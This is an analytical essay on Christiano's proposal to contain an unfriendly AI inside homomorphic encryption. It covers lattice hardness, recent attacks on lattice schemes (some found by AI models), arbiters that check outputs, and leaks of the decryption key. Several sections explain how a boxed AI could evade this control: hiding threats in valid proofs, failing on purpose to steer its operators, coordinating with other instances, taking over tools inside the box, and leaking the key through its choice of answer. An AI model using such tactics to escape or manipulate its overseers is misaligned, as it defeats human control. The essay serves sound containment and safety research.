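Even if all these conditions hold, the encryption itself has to be secure, and nobody has proved that it is. A proof that fully homomorphic encryption is secure would also prove that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is not equal to NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A key generator turns random numbers into a public key and a secret key. Given only the public key, anyone can check a guess at those random numbers by running the generator again and comparing the result. If P equalled NP, an attacker could also find the right numbers quickly and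 recover the secret key.

Even if P and NP differ, secure homomorphic encryption may not exist. One participant in the 2010 discussion put the chance that it does at about 75% on that assumption. When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they usually mean that breaking it is at least as hard as solving some named problem, which they assume is hard.

For the homomorphic schemes in use, the named problems are about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, described by a set of arrows whose whole-number combinations reach every point. The standard problem is to find the shortest arrow between two different grid points when the given arrows are all long. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for thousands of dimensions. Learning with errors, the problem behind TFHE and its relatives, reduces to lattice problems of this kind.

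In the discussion under his blog post *That IACR preprint*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2024) explained that the difficulty depends on the precision required. Finding an arrow within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A fast method has been known for decades for finding an arrow that may be exponentially too long. Cryptography relies on cases in between, where the arrow may be too long by a factor such as √*n* in *n* dimensions. Those cases still seem hard, but they are almost certainly not NP-hard, so even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether these schemes are secure.

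### Outthinking a cipher

Several readers in 2010 expected the encryption to fail for a more basic reason. One thought the boxed AI would most likely break the code, since humans designed it and humans break codes fairly routinely. Another wrote that every cryptographic scheme so far had either failed or was expected to, and asked whether having been "wrong about lattices" would be any consolation after the AI took over the world. A critic of the whole approach said that barriers that merely look confusing to their builders are a poor defence against an opponent that may understand the system far better.

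Christiano answered that, if his assumptions are true, the barrier would look confusing to anything that can exist in the physical universe. "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right," he wrote. He listed ways he might be wrong: a mistake in the proof, unexpected physics, a lattice problem that quantum computers can solve, or an overestimate of how hard the best attack is. Whether any of these is true is settled before anyone starts the program, and the program's intelligence cannot change it.

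He seems correct about that, but his critics could put their point differently. The main evidence that lattice problems are hard is that people have tried to solve them and failed, which is better evidence about human mathematicians than about what a superintelligence could find. The dispute is then about how far to trust the assumption that these problems are hard. Christiano did not trust the guarantees "all that much", but thought that if the scheme proved insecure, the operator would have lost only a little time. That is true only if the operator would have run the program anyway. Years later, when he no longer endorsed the proposal, he still considered its cryptography fine.

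If the assumption were false, some fast algorithm could distinguish *P* from *P*₀ by their ciphertexts, and the proof of containment would fail. But that alone would not let the program out. Before the difference could affect anything, something outside the box would have to run that algorithm, or a physical process would have to do equivalent work, which a cooling fan, for example, does not do by accident.

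The boxed program might discover the algorithm, and might even work out the secret key if its data included the public key. But this knowledge would remain encrypted along with the rest of its memory. To send a signal, the program would also have to predict the ciphertexts that represent its own bits, which seems to require the operator's random numbers. The operator can also withhold the public key, leaving the program no key to attack. If the attack needs a quantum computer, a program running on a classical machine also lacks the necessary hardware.

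The greater danger is a person or another AI outside the box. Anyone who had copied the ciphertexts could decrypt them once an attack on the encryption became practical, then run the dangerous program without containment. An operator should therefore destroy the ciphertexts after the run, even if no attack is known.

### How lattice assumptions have fared

In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a paper claiming an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The algorithm would have found lattice vectors within a factor of about *n*^4.5 of the shortest, where earlier efficient methods guaranteed only exponential factors. Chen did not claim a full quantum break of learning with errors, which Aaronson wrote would "lay waste" to fully homomorphic encryption, among much else. Other researchers found a bug, and Chen withdrew the claim within about ten days.

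While Chen's claim still stood, Smart worked out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* which schemes the attack would break. Leaving out smaller factors, Chen's method needed *q* to be at least β⁴*m*², where *q* is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, β is the typical size of the random error, and *m* is the number of noisy equations available to the attacker. BGV keeps β at about 5 and can have a *q* of around 2¹⁰²⁴. With Smart's figure of about 2²⁵ for *m*, the threshold is only about 2⁶⁰, so the attack would have worked. TFHE uses much larger errors, with β near 2³² and *q* at 2⁶⁴, so β⁴ alone is 2¹²⁸, far above *q*, and the attack would have failed. TFHE is also better suited to a box that runs arbitrary code, so the more practical scheme would also have been the safer one against this attack.

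The next alarm came in August 2026 from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 quantum algorithm had helped inspire Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers. In *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon (2026) claimed an efficient way to find a secret number from many quantum states, each combining two values that differ by that number. Earlier work had shown that such a method would allow efficient quantum attacks on learning with errors.

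Specialists began checking the draft at once. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer at the defence company Anduril, concluded that one of its central lemmas was false (Ivezic, 2026, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*). Less than two weeks after Simon submitted the paper, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself cannot work, so Simon's proof cannot be repaired.

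Measuring each quantum state produces a random number, called its label, and Simon's algorithm in effect uses only the leading third of the label's digits. Gupte and colleagues showed that these digits reveal almost nothing about the last bit of the secret. Any advantage over guessing shrinks like 2^(−*n*/3), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. They released their proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. In a post that day, the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) concluded that the computation required, relative to the chance of success, is at least 2^(*n*/9), which is exponential. Simon posted a revised version on 8 October, but according to Ivezic's update of 11 October, the refutation had not been withdrawn.

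The two episodes give limited reassurance. Both claims came from serious researchers, and both failed under scrutiny within two weeks. But refuting one attack shows only that this attack does not work. Gupte and colleagues indicated that a better algorithm of the same type would probably need to make much fuller use of the labels.

### AI systems as codebreakers

By 2026 the codebreakers included AI systems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher for stored and transmitted data, reduced from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack required 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker and did not threaten the full cipher.

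The other attack was on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme for digital signatures that had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards institute. Experts had been able to test the scheme for weaknesses since 2022. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model took a few hours on one server to recover working substitutes for two signing keys of HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a target for attacks. Anthropic said its model had largely conducted the research itself, while humans supplied direction, computing power and extensive verification (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after publication. A separate team attacked HAWK by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

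HAWK depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, so its failure does not directly affect homomorphic encryption. A less publicised result does concern a homomorphic scheme, one published in a peer-reviewed journal in August 2026. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik, who has a doctorate in computer science but not in cryptography, described using AI to examine the scheme and finding a flaw on the day he started. For some of the error distributions that the scheme allowed, its encoding removed the noise, and in the usual case anyone could then compute the secret key from the public key. The toy scheme fails for the same reason without noise. An operator who had adopted the published scheme because of its proof could have had no secrecy.

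On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two structured versions of learning with errors, and said that unreleased Claude models had found it. In these versions the random lists follow an algebraic pattern, which makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster. If designers make a scheme more secure by enlarging the algebraic blocks, the amount of computation the algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the block size. Cryptographers had expected roughly exponential growth.

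The attack is far from feasible at practical sizes. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* cites an assessment by the cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards built on Module-LWE. One researcher told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the result "is not a concern right now". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that three companion papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

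The reassurance about the NIST standards does not automatically apply to a box. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the size of their algebraic blocks at 256 and gain security by using more blocks. BGV uses much larger blocks, typically of size 32,768 or 65,536 on Smart's figures, and larger blocks favour the new attack. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, judged that the attack affected BFV and CKKS but not GSW, a much slower homomorphic scheme based on plain learning with errors. TFHE falls between them because it encrypts its bits with plain learning with errors but normally uses a structured version in its bootstrapping key.

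IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. It attributes them to OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Such attacks would matter more for a box because anyone with enough ordinary computers could run them on copied ciphertexts. But one sentence in a trade magazine is weak evidence for such a large claim.

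These results strengthen the sceptics' case, since AI systems well short of superintelligence found flaws that experts had missed. They also suggest a precaution. An operator could have the best available AI systems attack the chosen scheme before running anything dangerous, and abandon it if they succeeded. But the operator would have no good replacement. For ordinary encryption, the review group recommends combining schemes that depend on different kinds of mathematics, but the efficient homomorphic schemes all depend on lattices. Buterin responded, in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, that cryptographers "desperately need" other foundations for computing on hidden data, at least as a backup.

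## Letting out only an answer that passes a check

The proof of containment no longer applies once the operator decrypts something that depends on the boxed program. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed getting an answer out by decrypting as little as possible, and only after an automatic check by the arbiter.

### From an encrypted message to one readable bit

Suppose the operator wants the two prime factors of 8,633. The boxed program gets an output channel of 14 bits, enough for two numbers of up to 127 each, and writes its answer there in encrypted form. After the fixed number of steps, the operator erases the program and keeps only the 14 ciphertexts.

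The evaluator then runs the arbiter on them. For this problem, the arbiter is a small circuit that multiplies the two numbers, compares the product with 8,633 digit by digit, and checks that the first number is greater than 1 and smaller than the second. It outputs one encrypted bit. The operator decrypts this bit and stops if it is 0. If it is 1, the operator also decrypts the message and reads 89 and 97. Exactly one of the 16,384 messages the channel can carry passes the check.

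The program no longer exists by the time the arbiter runs. One reader imagined the boxed AI deleting the arbiter and replacing it with an imitation. Christiano replied that his own picture of an AI and an arbiter sharing a cage was a little misleading. It is more as if the AI passes a slip of paper out of the cage for the arbiter to examine.

If the check runs under encryption, a message that fails affects the outside world only through the single bit that reports the failure. Another reader suggested that an unencrypted program could do the checking and would be only somewhat easier to attack. But a machine running that program would hold the message in plaintext, so its heat and radiation would depend on what the boxed program wrote.

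Another worry was that a curious operator would decrypt a failed message just to see what it was. Christiano agreed that this was a problem, and hoped that cryptographers could design a restricted key that opens only approved outputs. A simpler precaution uses the same arithmetic as an encrypted branch. The evaluator multiplies each bit of the message by the pass bit, all under encryption, and deletes the originals. The products equal the message if it passed, but are all 0 if it failed, which leaves the operator nothing to read. This does not help if somebody has kept a copy of the original ciphertexts.

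### Why the arbiter has to be simple

The boxed program can send only one bit to humans before it passes the check, but one reader pointed out that it can send millions of bits to the arbiter. Another reader asked why the arbiter should be any more immune to a superintelligence than a human guard.

Christiano replied that the arbiter is simple and that the AI's only interaction with it is one string of bits, of a length agreed beforehand. Programmers can prove how a simple program will behave on every such string. His rule was "don't make an arbiter more powerful than you can verify", and he thought that arbiters simple enough to verify in 2010 would already be useful.

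Running the arbiter as a fixed circuit prevents one common attack. Hackers often take over ordinary software by sending it data that overwrites part of its memory and makes the machine run their instructions. A fixed circuit has no instructions to overwrite, and its single output wire can only carry a 0 or a 1. The remaining risk is that the circuit passes a message it should have rejected.

Accepting a bad answer is a far more serious error than rejecting a good one. A wrong rejection loses the operator a run, but if the arbiter would accept even one bad answer, a superintelligence may find that answer and send it. Ordinary testing gives little protection, because the boxed program does not choose its message at random. If the arbiter wrongly accepts one message in a trillion, a million random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the fault.

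Careful programming is not enough either. In the comments on Christiano's next post, one reader set the standard for very good code at one error per 10,000 lines and cited a NASA project with one per 500,000. At those rates, a 1,000-line arbiter would have roughly a 10% or 0.2% chance, respectively, of containing an error. A formal proof that the arbiter is correct covers every possible message, including those that nobody thought to test.

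Mathematical proofs suit this kind of arbiter well. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, so a short program can check it. The checker does not have to decide whether a statement is true. If the statement has no proof, every supposed proof contains a faulty step, and the checker rejects it. One commenter objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable checker impossible, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Others replied that this confuses checking a proof with finding one.

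For checks too complicated to verify, a reader proposed using several arbiters and releasing a message only if all of them accept it. The reader argued that a superintelligence with a 50% chance of being able to fool each of two arbiters would have only a 25% chance of being able to fool both. Another reader objected that this multiplication is valid only if the arbiters' weaknesses are independent, which nobody could be confident of. The objection seems right, since programmers who write two versions of a check may share a misunderstanding of what it should test. Extra arbiters can still help, but the operator can't reliably quantify how much.

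The arbiter must also be out of the boxed program's reach. In a later discussion of training AI systems under encryption, one participant accepted that the system could not hack its way out, but pointed out that it could still take full control of everything inside the box, including the training procedure and any tools researchers had put there to inspect it. It could then show the researchers whatever would persuade them to open the box further. Christiano's procedure protects the arbiter from this because the operator supplies it as a fresh circuit after erasing the program. The program may still have produced anything else the operator takes from the box, such as a progress report or a measurement of the system's goals.

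### Counting the influence

A release of *k* bits can carry one of at most 2^*k* messages. Safety depends on how many of these the boxed program can choose between, and the arbiter reduces that number. If *N* answers pass, the program can pick any of them, which gives it log₂ *N* bits of influence. A problem with 1,024 valid answers therefore lets through up to 10 bits, however long the answers are. The program can also fail on purpose, which adds one more outcome.

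| What the operator decrypts | Outcomes open to the program | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 2 | 1 bit |
| The answer to a problem with one valid answer | 2 (that answer, or a fail) | 1 bit |
| The answer to a problem with 1,024 valid answers | 1,025 | just over 10 bits |
| The message of a new AI that passed a safety test | one for each AI that would pass, or a fail | depends on the test |
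| Unchecked text of 8,192 characters | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 65,536 bits |

A bare pass or fail can be useful. Christiano's example was an arbiter that reports only whether the AI found a very simple program that predicts some body of physical data. If it did, physicists would know that a simple theory exists and is worth looking for.

The second row is the most attractive because the operator receives the whole answer and the boxed program cannot influence its content. The factors of 8,633, for example, are 89 and 97 no matter which program finds them. When a problem has several valid answers, the program influences the operator by choosing which one to provide, as Christiano noted. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (20 December 2010), gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof might be valid and still contain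 an encoded threat. A theorem can have an enormous number of valid proofs, since the program can choose the order of the steps and add unnecessary ones.

In the fourth row, Hal's influence depends on how strict the safety test is. Hal may pick any successor that passes, and the operator then reads a message written by that successor. If the test is sound, every successor Hal can pick is safe, but otherwise reading the message could be as dangerous as reading one from Hal.

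There may be no test for free text. A filter for harmful messages would need to recognise harm in general. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient general-purpose output filter can do this in the worst case, although filters are easy to build where harm is easy to check.

The count has two limits as a measure of safety. First, it adds up over runs. An operator who asks thirty yes/no questions has released up to 30 bits, enough to select among about a billion outcomes. Second, it measures the program's control over the answer, not how dangerous the answer is. Christiano warned that a typical solution might be disastrous even if nobody chose it for that purpose; perhaps almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. An arbiter that tested only whether a compound kills tumours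 would let such a cure through.

Commenting on *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a reader suggested that an output of 2¹⁶ bits might be too short to persuade somebody to release a superintelligence, but was not sure. Terrisse thought this was far too much to let out. At eight bits per character, it comes to 8,192 characters, or about three pages of text, which seemed to him more than enough to convince someone. He expected even 256 bits to be too much if people outside the box examined them thoroughly. For comparison, he mentioned that the Arecibo message, a picture astronomers beamed into space in 1974, has 1,679 bits.

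Neither of them had evidence about where the limit lies. Terrisse is surely right about three pages, since people have talked others into serious mistakes with less. His lower figure is harder to judge. In ordinary text, 256 bits is 32 characters, which is too short for an argument but long enough for a web address or a password. There is little risk if the operator only reads the characters and files them away, but visiting the address may connect the operator to a much longer message.

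### Certifying a safe AI

The arbiter's task is hardest in Christiano's original example, where it has to recognise a safe superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, commented that this use makes sense only if people can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it, can build a hostile superintelligence, and still cannot build a friendly one directly. He gave this combination a very low probability.

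His reason was that the proofs he had in mind would accompany an AI from the start, while well-intentioned people build it, and would show that it keeps its goals each time it modifies itself. They would not work on a finished AI "handed you by a hostile superintelligence". Checking such an AI would take considerably stronger techniques, and he expected researchers to be able to build a safe AI themselves before they had those techniques. Another reader compared such a test to a space suit for horses, which nobody ever needed because engineers who could reach the Moon could also build electric rovers.

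Christiano, by contrast, believed that a friendliness test would be hard to devise but "likely to be significantly easier than actually finding an FAI" (a friendly AI). He added in the discussion that the arbiter would not have to judge every possible program. It could accept only programs of some special form, and anyone who can prove even one AI friendly already has such a test.

This restriction is unavoidable. *Design implement and verify* argues that no procedure can decide for every AI whether it is friendly. For any program *X*, there could be an AI that behaves perfectly but runs *X* in the background and turns harmful if *X* ever finishes. A perfect friendliness test would reveal whether *X* finishes, which would solve the halting problem. An arbiter can get around this by rejecting every AI that lacks a valid proof of its friendliness. It would reject many friendly AIs, but those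 errors are harmless.

The boxed program would then have to find the proof, and the arbiter would only have to check it. Checking a formal proof of *n* bits takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*, while a blind search may have to go through 2^*n* candidates. When a reader assumed that Yudkowsky thought proofs of friendliness were also easier to check than to produce, Yudkowsky replied that this was false. Asked why, he said he had tried to write an explanation but had given up because it was too long.

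Without his explanation, the best case against Christiano comes from other comments. One reply to Yudkowsky argued that he underestimated how much a superintelligence could help by writing the proof, but said that the real question was whether anyone has a formal language for defining friendliness. Finding such a language might be as hard as the original problem. Another reader wrote that the difficulty lies in choosing the axioms. A participant in another discussion said that even for an aircraft autopilot, engineers prove only properties such as that the code never hangs. A proof that an AI is good for humanity would need a definition of "good for humanity" as exact as that of a prime number. If the definition had a gap, a hostile superintelligence could supply a flawless proof about an AI that exploits the gap.

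A commenter suggested that the boxed program could give its proof as a series of friendliness-preserving changes to an AI already known to be friendly. An arbiter could check each change. But the operator would already need a friendly AI, which Hal could at most make more capable.

The wider disagreement has continued. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls for using mathematical proof to design systems that stay safe even against hostile AGIs. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* summarises Christiano's general outlook as "verification is easier than generation" and disputes it. Its author expects that close research would show almost any household object, from a keyboard to a refrigerator, to be bad in ways that a buyer does not notice. One response was that a complex object such as an air conditioner is plausibly much harder to validate than a mathematical proof, and that researchers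 could perhaps require an AI to prove that its work is sound.

Christiano seems right about proofs, and Yudkowsky about friendly AI. Once somebody has stated a theorem exactly, a machine can check a proof of it no matter who wrote the proof. Nobody has stated friendliness as a theorem, so a box that returns answers would more plausibly be used first on a mathematics or engineering problem with an exact test than on friendly AI.

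### When the program returns nothing

The boxed program can always fail the check on purpose. Christiano allowed for this, and took a failure to mean that Hal "would rather not give us a friendly AI".

One reader compared Hal to an inventor whom a dictator has locked in a dungeon and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor agrees, then stalls, shows off impressive prototypes, asks for more materials and waits for a chance to escape. Others pointed out that Hal can do none of this, because it can only submit an answer or let its time run out. It cannot report progress or ask for anything, and its keepers cannot tell whether it is working or refusing to.

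Even so, silence may be Hal's best move. A reader noted that people who get nothing from the first attempt may try again with a similar design, possibly with more resources. The resulting AI would be much more likely to pursue Hal's goals than any friendly AI that Hal could have designed. So Hal may do better by failing and waiting for its keepers to try again. This strategy requires Hal to predict how people will respond to the failure, but not to communicate with the second AI.

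An operator can remove this incentive by deciding in advance that a failed run will never lead to a more generous one. The decision would be hard to keep, because the operator cannot tell a deliberate failure from a genuine one. The problem may have no solution, or the program may not be capable enough to find one, in which case the natural response is to give it more computing power. Each time the operator adjusts the design after a failure, the bits released by the failed program, however few, help determine what runs next, which is the operator's most important decision.

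### Rewards, punishments and genies

Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, tries to give the boxed program a reason to answer. It describes the program as a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy humanity but cares even more about its own release. In practical terms, this is an AI that wants somebody to press a reward button before a punishment button. The operator commits to pressing the reward button if the answer passes the check and the punishment button if it fails, and destroys the AI in either case. The filter accepts messages for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends, so that the AI can't send signals through its timing.

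The operator sees only pass or fail, but can still extract a long answer by asking many questions, each of a new genie. Suppose a theorem has two proofs of four bits, 1011 and 1110, and none shorter. The operator asks for a proof of one bit, then two, then three, and each genie fails. A genie asked for four bits passes. The next genie is asked for a four-bit proof starting with 0 and fails, so the first bit must be 1. A genie asked for one starting with 10 passes. The genies asked for one starting with 100 and for 1010 itself both fail, which leaves 1011.

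This takes two questions per bit. Christiano also described a faster version that adds random constraints, each of which about half of the possible proofs satisfy. With 1,024 valid proofs, ten constraints would leave about one. The operator finds the right length and the right number of constraints by binary search, then lets the last genie send the whole proof. About 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion bits long.

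Both versions are meant to keep the genies from choosing the proof. If 1110 contained a hidden threat, a single genie asked for any valid proof would send that one. The series of questions leads to 1011 instead, as long as every genie answers whenever it can.

Readers challenged this proviso. Suppose the genie that is asked for a proof starting with 10 withholds 1011. The arbiter reports a fail, the operator concludes that the second bit is 1, and the remaining questions lead to 1110. The hidden threat gets out because one genie accepted punishment.

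Christiano replied that no genie would do this, because by assumption each cares more about its own reward than about anything the others could gain. His critics answered that genies that reason the same way can predict one another and coordinate without contact. An escaped superintelligence might compensate the genie that made the sacrifice, or undo its punishment in a way nobody had foreseen. A later comment added that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which one would have to lose.

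Christiano first conceded that he could not prove his claim about the genies. For instance, an AI might pass up its reward because it suspected it was in a simulation and would get the real reward only if it held back. He later added the note "This scheme doesn't work at all" and referred readers to comments by Wei Dai and a user called cousin_it. He still thought the earlier post about the box had held up surprisingly well.

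The scheme failed because a fail is less trustworthy than a pass. The arbiter has verified a pass, but a fail may mean that no answer exists, that the program could not find one, or that it hid one. Drawing conclusions from fails therefore lets the program steer the result. The factoring problem needs only a pass, so although the program can withhold 89 and 97, it cannot get the operator to read any other pair of numbers.

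## Protecting the decryption key

To get an answer out of the box, the operator must keep a secret key that can decrypt far more than the answer. Anyone with the key and a copy of the ciphertexts can read the boxed program, its memory and every message the arbiter rejected, and can then run the program without a box. Someone might do this out of curiosity alone. If the operator used a chain of keys for bootstrapping, the last key gives access to everything, because it decrypts the key before it, and so on back to the first.

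An operator who doesn't want an answer from the program can destroy the unencrypted secret key before the run begins, because the evaluator needs only the public key and an encrypted copy of the secret key. If the operator does want an answer, the key, or something that can perform part of its function, must survive until the end of the run.

### Where the key can leak

| Stage | Readable secrets on the machine | Is the boxed program running? |
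|---|---|---|
| Generating the keys | The secret key | No |
| Encrypting the program | The program and the random numbers in its ciphertexts | No |
| Evaluation | None | Yes |
| Decryption | The secret key and the answer | No, if the operator has erased it |

Leaks during evaluation do no harm while the encryption holds, because the evaluator has no readable secrets. The other three stages compute on unencrypted secrets, which a side channel such as radiation or timing could expose. A leak while the operator encrypts the program would reveal the program, and a leak during key generation or decryption could reveal the key.

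In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano warned that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from sufficiently exhaustive sensor data, because computations with the key usually give off some radiation. If Hal's information about the world included radio recordings made near the operator's office on the day the key was generated, Hal might find traces of the key in them.

If Hal learned the key, it could not simply announce it, since its thoughts stay encrypted. But the proof of containment would no longer apply, because the usual definition of secure encryption covers only messages chosen without knowledge of the secret key. The operator can prevent this by collecting all of Hal's data before generating the key. Decryption is harder to protect because it happens after the run, when other people or AI systems may already have copies of the ciphertexts and need only the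 key to read them.

Christiano suggested doing the computations involving the key on a quantum computer, which could "probably guarantee that no data was leaked". This is presumably because anything in the surroundings that picks up information about a quantum computation also disturbs it.

### The Bell 131-B2

The American military learned during the Second World War that a machine using a perfect cipher can still leak its messages. Bell Telephone supplied the military with a machine called the 131-B2, which encrypted teleprinter messages by combining them with a key, often a one-time pad on paper tape. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine advanced, and these spikes were enough to read the message.

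According to the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) declassified history of the episode, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field. Bell's engineers therefore set up their equipment in a New York building about 25 metres across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for an hour and within a few hours had recovered about three quarters of the text.

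Terrisse used this case in his 2023 post and wrote that the attempts to fix the machine failed. According to the NSA history, Bell did build a shielded and filtered version, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance very difficult. Commanders were instead to control a zone about 30 metres across around their communications centres.

The proof of the one-time pad was correct, but it covers only an eavesdropper who sees nothing except the ciphertext. The 131-B2 also handled the message and the key, and its emissions depended on both. Terrisse pointed out that this kind of leak occurs during encryption, not evaluation. In a box, the machine that decrypts the answer is exposed in the same way. Since its job is small, perhaps decrypting a single bit, the operator could use the heavy shielding that the Signal Corps found impractical for everyday use.

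### How a published answer can reveal the key

Shielding does not help if the answer itself reveals the key. In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that this can happen with CKKS, the scheme that works with approximate numbers. An observer who has both a ciphertext and its decrypted result can learn about the key from the small error left in the result.

A toy version of learning with errors shows how. Let the secret key be the list (3, 5), let the arithmetic wrap around at 101, and let the spacing Δ be 10. One ciphertext is the list (4, 1) and the number 59. To decrypt it, the operator computes 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17 and subtracts this from 59, which leaves 42. For a second ciphertext, (2, 3) and 50, the operator subtracts 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 21 from 50, which leaves 29.

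An exact scheme rounds these numbers to 40 and 30 and returns 4 and 3. CKKS keeps the error as part of the result and returns 4.2 and 2.9. An observer who has the ciphertexts can then work backwards. If *x* and *y* are the two entries of the key,

4*x* + *y* = 59 − 42 = 17,

2*x* + 3*y* = 50 − 29 = 21,

and the only solution is (3, 5). With the rounded results, the right-hand sides would be 19 and 20, and the observer would get the useless answer (34, 85). Trial and error would still find such a small key, but for a key with hundreds of entries, correcting for the unknown errors is the learning-with-errors problem itself. The observer does not need to know the correct answers in advance, as *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on training AI models jointly under encryption, points out.

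In 2024, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues described an attack that extends to the basic forms of BFV, BGV and TFHE, exact schemes that cryptographers had believed were immune. It exploits the small chance that an exact scheme decrypts wrongly. Suppose that a ciphertext hides 0 and has an error of 2. Adding two copies gives an error of 4, which still rounds to 0, but adding three gives an error of 6, which rounds to 10, so the operator reads 1. An observer who sees this failure knows that the error was 2 and can use it to write an exact equation about the key. Enough of these equations reveal the whole key.

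*Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reviews a version of this attack in which a dishonest server deliberately causes decryption errors and uses timing information to find the noise in fewer attempts. The attack recovered a 630-bit TFHE key with 19,838 queries to the key holder, and a 500-bit key for FHEW, an earlier scheme in the same family, with 7,565. A box that decrypts one bit and one answer gives an attacker far fewer chances.

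### Defences against this leak

For CKKS, the usual defence is noise flooding. Before publishing a result, the operator adds fresh random noise large enough to hide the original error. This makes the result less precise, and the required noise grows with the number of results the operator publishes. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the noise needs to grow only with the square root of that number, rather than in direct proportion to it, as a simpler analysis required. For 10,000 results, the noise has to be 100 times as wide as for one result, instead of 10,000 times as wide, which saves between six and seven bits of precision.

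Flooding can still fail if the operator misjudges the original error. OpenFHE, an open-source library, offers flooding in an experimental mode. The user first runs the computation to estimate the error, then generates a fresh key for the real run. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) notes that attackers can bypass the protection if the user chose the parameters for one computation but performs another. The paper uses the default mode for its own demonstrations and claims no protection against this attack, so an operator cannot assume that standard settings include the defence.

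Exact schemes need a different remedy. If decryption never fails, a correct result reveals nothing about the key beyond what the result itself implies. Developers therefore try to make failures extremely rare. The simplest way is to use larger parameters, but these slow the computation. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a paper from the TFHE software developer Zama, instead proposes reducing the growth of errors in modulus switching, a step that converts ciphertexts to smaller numbers. A box needs a very low failure rate anyway because its programs run for a long time.

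### If the boxed program chooses the answer

In the research on these attacks, the threat comes from outside the encryption and the encrypted data are harmless. In a box, however, a hostile program chooses the values that the operator decrypts. Any conclusions drawn from this difference are inferences.

With CKKS, the error in a result depends on the secret key and on the values in the computation. A boxed program might choose values that produce unusually large errors. An operator who estimated the error with a harmless program of the same size could then add too little noise to hide them. The operator would have to allow for the worst values that any program could produce, or avoid publishing raw CKKS results.

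An exact scheme gives the program much less opportunity to expose the key. As long as decryption succeeds, the answer depends only on what the program wrote, and the program has no access to the errors in its own ciphertexts, so it cannot tell which values would decrypt incorrectly. It could still leak the key deliberately if it had worked out the key from the public key. A 630-bit key fits into 79 characters of text. A program asked for a proof could encode the key in the order of the steps, and an accomplice with copies of the ciphertexts could then decrypt them all. The program could not hide the key in a valid answer if the problem had only one.

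Withholding the public key from the program prevents such a leak. Destroying the ciphertexts also helps, but only if no copies remain when the operator publishes the answer. Without the numbers in the ciphertexts, an observer can't use the published answer to form an equation to solve.

### A key that opens only the answer

Christiano's restricted key, which he called "gimped", would open only approved outputs, and the operator would destroy the original key. To prove security fully, he wanted to shred the key altogether and use a new cryptographic tool to reveal the final message. He agreed with a critic that this was probably impossible on classical computers, but said he had reasonably good evidence that quantum mechanics would allow it.

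Ordinary homomorphic encryption already allows a rough version of the limited key:

1. The operator encrypts the boxed program under key A and gives the evaluator a copy of key A encrypted under key B.
2. After the run, the arbiter checks the answer under encryption, and the evaluator replaces a failed answer with zeros.
3. The evaluator refreshes only this final answer with the encrypted copy of key A, as in bootstrapping, so that the answer is now under key B.
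4. The operator destroys key A and its encrypted copy, then uses key B to open the answer.

After the fourth step, key B alone cannot decrypt an old copy of the program, which is still encrypted under key A. But anyone who saved the encrypted copy of key A could use key B to recover key A and then decrypt the program.

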